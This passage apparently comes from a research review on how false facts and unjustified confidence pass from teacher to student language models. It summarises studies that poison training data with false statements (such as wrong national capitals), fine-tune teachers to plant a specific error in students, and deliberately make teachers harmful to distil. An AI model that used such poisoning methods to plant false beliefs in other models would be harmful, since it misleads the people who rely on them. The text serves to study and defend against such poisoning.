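In practice, a student model has often learned a fact before it is trained on a false version of it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested how well such knowledge survives by training language models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". After 500 false statements per country, two small Qwen2.5 models each rated the false capital as more likely than the true one in 18 of 33 cases. In the other 15, the smaller model still rated the true capital as more likely, but only by a factor of 1.2 per token, down from about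 100 million before the training.

After training on 1,000 statements per country, eight models preferred the false capital in 95.8–100% of direct comparisons. Tian and Rizoiu also had the models play a guessing game that did not appear in the training text. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a country's capital was one of four named cities. A fixed rule then used the answers to choose one of eight cities. The table gives results for four of the models.

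| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | Chooses false capital in the game | Game accuracy after false statements | Game accuracy after true statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 21.3% | 34.4% | 56.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 13.4% | 61.7% | 88.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 2.8% | 88.4% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 2.7% | 96.1% | 99.4% |

The larger models seem to have kept using their earlier knowledge on questions that looked unlike the training statements. The false statements still caused some errors on those questions. They could make a model choose the false capital, but the rule can also select a third city if some of the model's answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one.

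When a student is trained on both true and false statements about a fact, already knowing the fact makes it more likely to give the true answer. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, trained four Qwen2.5 models on text about 52 well-known facts and varied the share of false statements. The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when 10% of the statements were false, and 27–33% of the time when half were. A student without earlier knowledge would have favored neither answer at 50%. When at least 90% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer more than 55% of the time.

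Larger models can be more prone to repeating false facts. In Churina and colleagues' experiment, the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, had the highest rate of false answers, about 64%. *DATE-LM* (2025) changed half the training examples about each of 20 entities to the same wrong answer. Afterwards, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave the wrong answer to 44% of new questions and the right one to 37%. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model gave the wrong answer to 14% and the right one to 57%. A larger model can learn a repeated falsehood faster for the same reason that it learns true facts faster.

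False claims often have several parts, and a student can learn one without the others. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on Facebook posts from January 2020 claiming that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during that season's bushfires. The police said they had taken legal action against 183 people over the fires, but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting one. Of the model's 36 later answers about the fires, 15 included the claim of arson arrests, compared with one after training on unrelated text. Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183, while others gave numbers such as 133, 13 or 18. A developer who searched for "183" would have missed more than half of the false answers.

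### Which false facts teachers repeat

Language-model teachers make both scattered and consistent factual errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe a model that gave three different wrong answers when asked for the same date three times. They argue that training and testing reward guessing more than admitting uncertainty, so a model that lacks a fact tends to make up a plausible one.

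Models are usually less confident in facts they make up than in facts they have learned. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), researchers trained models on invented biographies, then asked them about people who were not in the biographies. The models were overconfident in the wrong details they gave, but less confident than they were about people in the training data. A teacher's confidence is not lowered in this way for a falsehood that was common in its training text, because it learned the falsehood in the same way as a true fact.

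Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans showed early on, with a set of questions called TruthfulQA, that language models repeat common human falsehoods. Krestnikov describes the experiments with false rules in mathematical text, where correct solutions gained no advantage, as a controlled version of the same observation.

Asking a model again about a fact it got wrong often fails to produce the right answer. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) studied factual errors that led to further errors later in the same answer. When asked directly about the facts in question, three models gave the correct answer on only 2 of 111 items. This suggests that most of the errors were not momentary slips, though it doesn't show that the models repeated the same wrong answer each time.

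Other errors occur even though the model can give the right answer in another context. *HACK* (2025) found that 9–43% of such errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats in every sample, and asking the model to judge its own answers does not solve this problem. When Tan and colleagues asked Llama3.1-8B whether its answers to science questions were true, its judgements scored 0.76 on errors that varied between samples and 0.63 on errors it repeated, where guessing would score 0.5.

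### Confidence passed from teacher to student

A student can learn unjustified confidence along with a false answer. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher averaged 74.5% confidence on algebra questions but answered only 44.7% correctly. A student trained on its probabilities was 48% confident and 26.6% accurate. A classifier that took the teacher's internal activations as input had confidence that nearly matched its accuracy, and a student trained on its output was 35.5% confident and 29.4% accurate.

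A student can also learn from its labels how much confidence to state in words. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained three students that differed only in the source of their confidence labels. One student's labels came from a classifier applied to the model's activations, another's from agreement among the model's sampled answers, and the third's from the model's own stated confidence. Each student's stated confidence followed its labels, even on questions outside the training domain.

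The teacher's confidence can be justified for the teacher but not for the student. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied self-distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees a worked solution or feedback. If the student can solve a problem only 40% of the time, a teacher that has seen the solution may be 99% confident. The student then learns to express 99% confidence, although it won't see a solution before it answers.

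With one such method, Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence on science questions rose from 89.7% to 97.2%. Its accuracy rose more, from 31.0% to 49.1%, so the gap between the two narrowed from 58.7 to 48.1 points. The model was badly overconfident before distillation and remained so afterward.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues replace the teacher's stated confidence with the share of the student's own attempts that were correct. With a second distillation method, this lowered the student's average confidence from 93.5% to 77.0%, while its accuracy stayed at about 80%. This requires a way to check answers. If the attempts are compared only with a false reference answer, such as 1847, a student that always gives that answer will learn to be fully confident in it.

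Students do not always inherit their teacher's overconfidence. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) distilled an accurate but overconfident image classifier using mixup, which blends training images. The student kept the teacher's accuracy and was better calibrated. But mixup adds no information about which of the teacher's confident labels are false.

Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, deliberately made teachers unsuitable for distillation without reducing their own accuracy. Their students often gave fluent but false answers with no sign of doubt, mostly on questions that required factual knowledge. One student's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 68.9% to 27.6%. Zhan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had taught the teachers to guess confidently and that distillation passed this habit to the students, but they did not test that explanation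 separately.

### Following an error from teacher to student

To trace an error from a teacher to its student, researchers need one that the student would not make by itself. *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned teachers to end a list one item early about 20% of the time, an error the students almost never made on their own. Students trained on text these teachers wrote made the error at about the same rate.

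In on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text, the result depended on the training objective. One version trains the student towards the token the teacher would have written at each point, and it raised the students' error rate by 13–23 percentage points in 42 training steps. The standard version scores only the tokens the student wrote, and it raised the error rate by less than 0.05 points.

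Suppose the student makes the error with probability $p$ and the teacher with probability $q$. In a simplified calculation, the log-odds of the student's error change in proportion to

$$q-p \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(1-p)\left(\log\frac{q}{1-q}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

in the first and second versions respectively. At $q = 20\%$ and $p = 0.07\%$, these are about 0.2 and 0.004. In the standard version, the student therefore learns very slowly from an error that it hardly ever makes. Li and colleagues found that the formula predicts which version passes on the error, but not how quickly.

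The standard version could delay the error without preventing it. Over 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 students learned it. Qwen3 students that already made the error in 0.11% of their samples reached at least half the teacher's rate within 42 steps. The inherited error was easy to miss, because a student that ends a list early 20% of the time still has the correct list as its most probable output.

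These were errors in lists and database queries, not false facts about the world. The case closest to an isolated false fact was a teacher that replaced a real identifier with an arbitrary one ten tokens long. Students trained with the version that passed on the other errors learned not to give the real identifier, but they did not learn the teacher's replacement. A short false answer such as a year should be easier to learn than a long arbitrary string. If the student has no information about the composer, it may already give 1847 some probability, so even the standard version could reinforce that answer.

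### Remedies for one wrong year

The table applies several proposed remedies to the composer's birth year.

| Remedy | Scattered years | Always 1847 |
|---|---|---|
| More sentences from the same teacher | Make the lead of 1843 more reliable | Repeat the error |
| Majority vote | Selects 1843 | Selects 1847 |
| Confidence filter | May discard the fact, since 1843 has only 30% | Keeps 1847 if the teacher is confident |
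| Larger student | May help it extract the majority answer | May learn 1847 faster |
| Student that knows the right year | Adds support for 1843 | Can resist a limited number of false sentences |
| Second teacher with different errors | Adds independent votes | Reveals a disagreement |
| Verified birth years of other people | Help little | Help only if the errors share a pattern |
| Reliable source about this composer | Confirms 1843 | Supplies 1843 |

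When the teacher's error is consistent, repeated sampling and voting can't recover 1843, because the teacher never gives it. A strict confidence filter can also discard true answers while keeping false ones given with high certainty, since *HACK* and *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* both found that models gave many correct answers with low certainty.

The student's prior knowledge is most useful before the student trains on the false sentences. At that point, a developer could ask the student for the composer's birth year and set the teacher's sentences aside if the student confidently disagrees. Waiting until after training risks losing that knowledge, as Tian and Rizoiu's results with 500 statements show.

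Training on other facts can weaken prior knowledge too. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that after a model learned that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same thing about a meaningless code did not cause such mistakes. The paper attributes the damage to overlap between new and stored facts, and reports that self-distillation reduced it. But preserving a student's prior knowledge doesn't help if the student never knew the composer's birth year or had already learned the same wrong one.

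A second teacher can reveal the error but can't settle which answer is right. If the second teacher always gives 1843 and writes another 500 sentences, each year appears equally often in the student's training data. The developer needs a third independent source, or a reason to trust one teacher more.

Such disagreements should be common, since different models mostly repeat different errors. Tan and colleagues used this difference to improve a classifier that detects errors from a model's internal activations. For errors that Llama3.1-8B repeated on science questions, the classifier scored 0.79 using that model's activations alone and 0.87 when it also used activations from Qwen2.5-14B. The method needs labelled examples of right and wrong answers, and it is unlikely to catch a misconception that both models have learned.

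A student may also use the source or style of a text to choose between conflicting facts. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained Llama2-7B on invented biographies that gave each person two conflicting birth dates, with five texts for each date. The model favoured the date in newspaper-style text over the one in novel-style text for 80% of people, and the date in correctly spelled text over the one in misspelled text for 75%. A teacher that writes fluently could therefore make a student more likely to learn a false date.

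In another of their experiments, the texts named invented newspapers as their sources. When one group of newspapers agreed with other texts more often about some people, the model came to favour that group's claims about other people too. True answers to other questions can therefore help with an isolated fact if they teach the student which source is reliable, but not if the only source is the teacher that always answers 1847.

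Verified labels for other people have a similar limit. If a developer checks 100 birth years and finds 95 correct, they can estimate the teacher's accuracy but can't tell which of the unchecked years are wrong. The earlier result that a few true labels can show whether a linear student beats its teacher is also about average error, not any particular fact. Checking other people would help more if the five wrong years shared a cause, such as a reference book that lists baptism years as birth years.

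A verified label for this composer supplies the missing information, but its effect depends on how the developer uses it. Five correct sentences added to 500 false ones make up only 1% of the total. For a student without prior knowledge, each correct sentence would need a weight of more than 100 to make 1843 the most probable answer, so deleting the false sentences is simpler.

Checking each fact against outside sources can find errors that the student and both teachers share, provided the sources are right. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested AI systems that search documents and write reports. Without misleading documents, the systems never reached the false conclusions being tested. A single misleading document led them to those conclusions 54.7% of the time on average, and five documents raised the rate only slightly, to 58.3%.

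Sources that copied one another do not provide independent evidence. Manoj and colleagues therefore also check values against physical laws, which can expose an error even when only one paper reports the value. In an audit of 112 values that their software had accepted, 30 were defective, and simple checks that did not use the correct values caught 21 of those. The equivalent checks for a birth year are weak. The date of the composer's first symphony might exclude 1860, but it would probably allow both 1843 and 1847.

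Labelling a false sentence as false may not stop a model from believing it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on documents containing invented facts and added increasingly explicit warnings that the documents were false. The warnings made the models less likely to adopt egregious falsehoods, but not more plausible ones. A birth year that is wrong by four years is highly plausible, so a warning may not help there.

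Removing false sentences before training is also safer than correcting the student later. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training a model on text that no longer mentioned the affected countries, it gave the false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. Training on the true capitals restored the direct answers. But in one experiment, where false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected models scored only 10.8% in the guessing game, below the 12.5% expected by chance. Models given the same correction without the earlier false statements scored 88.4%, and corrected models that had seen the false statements alongside true ones scored 82.7%.
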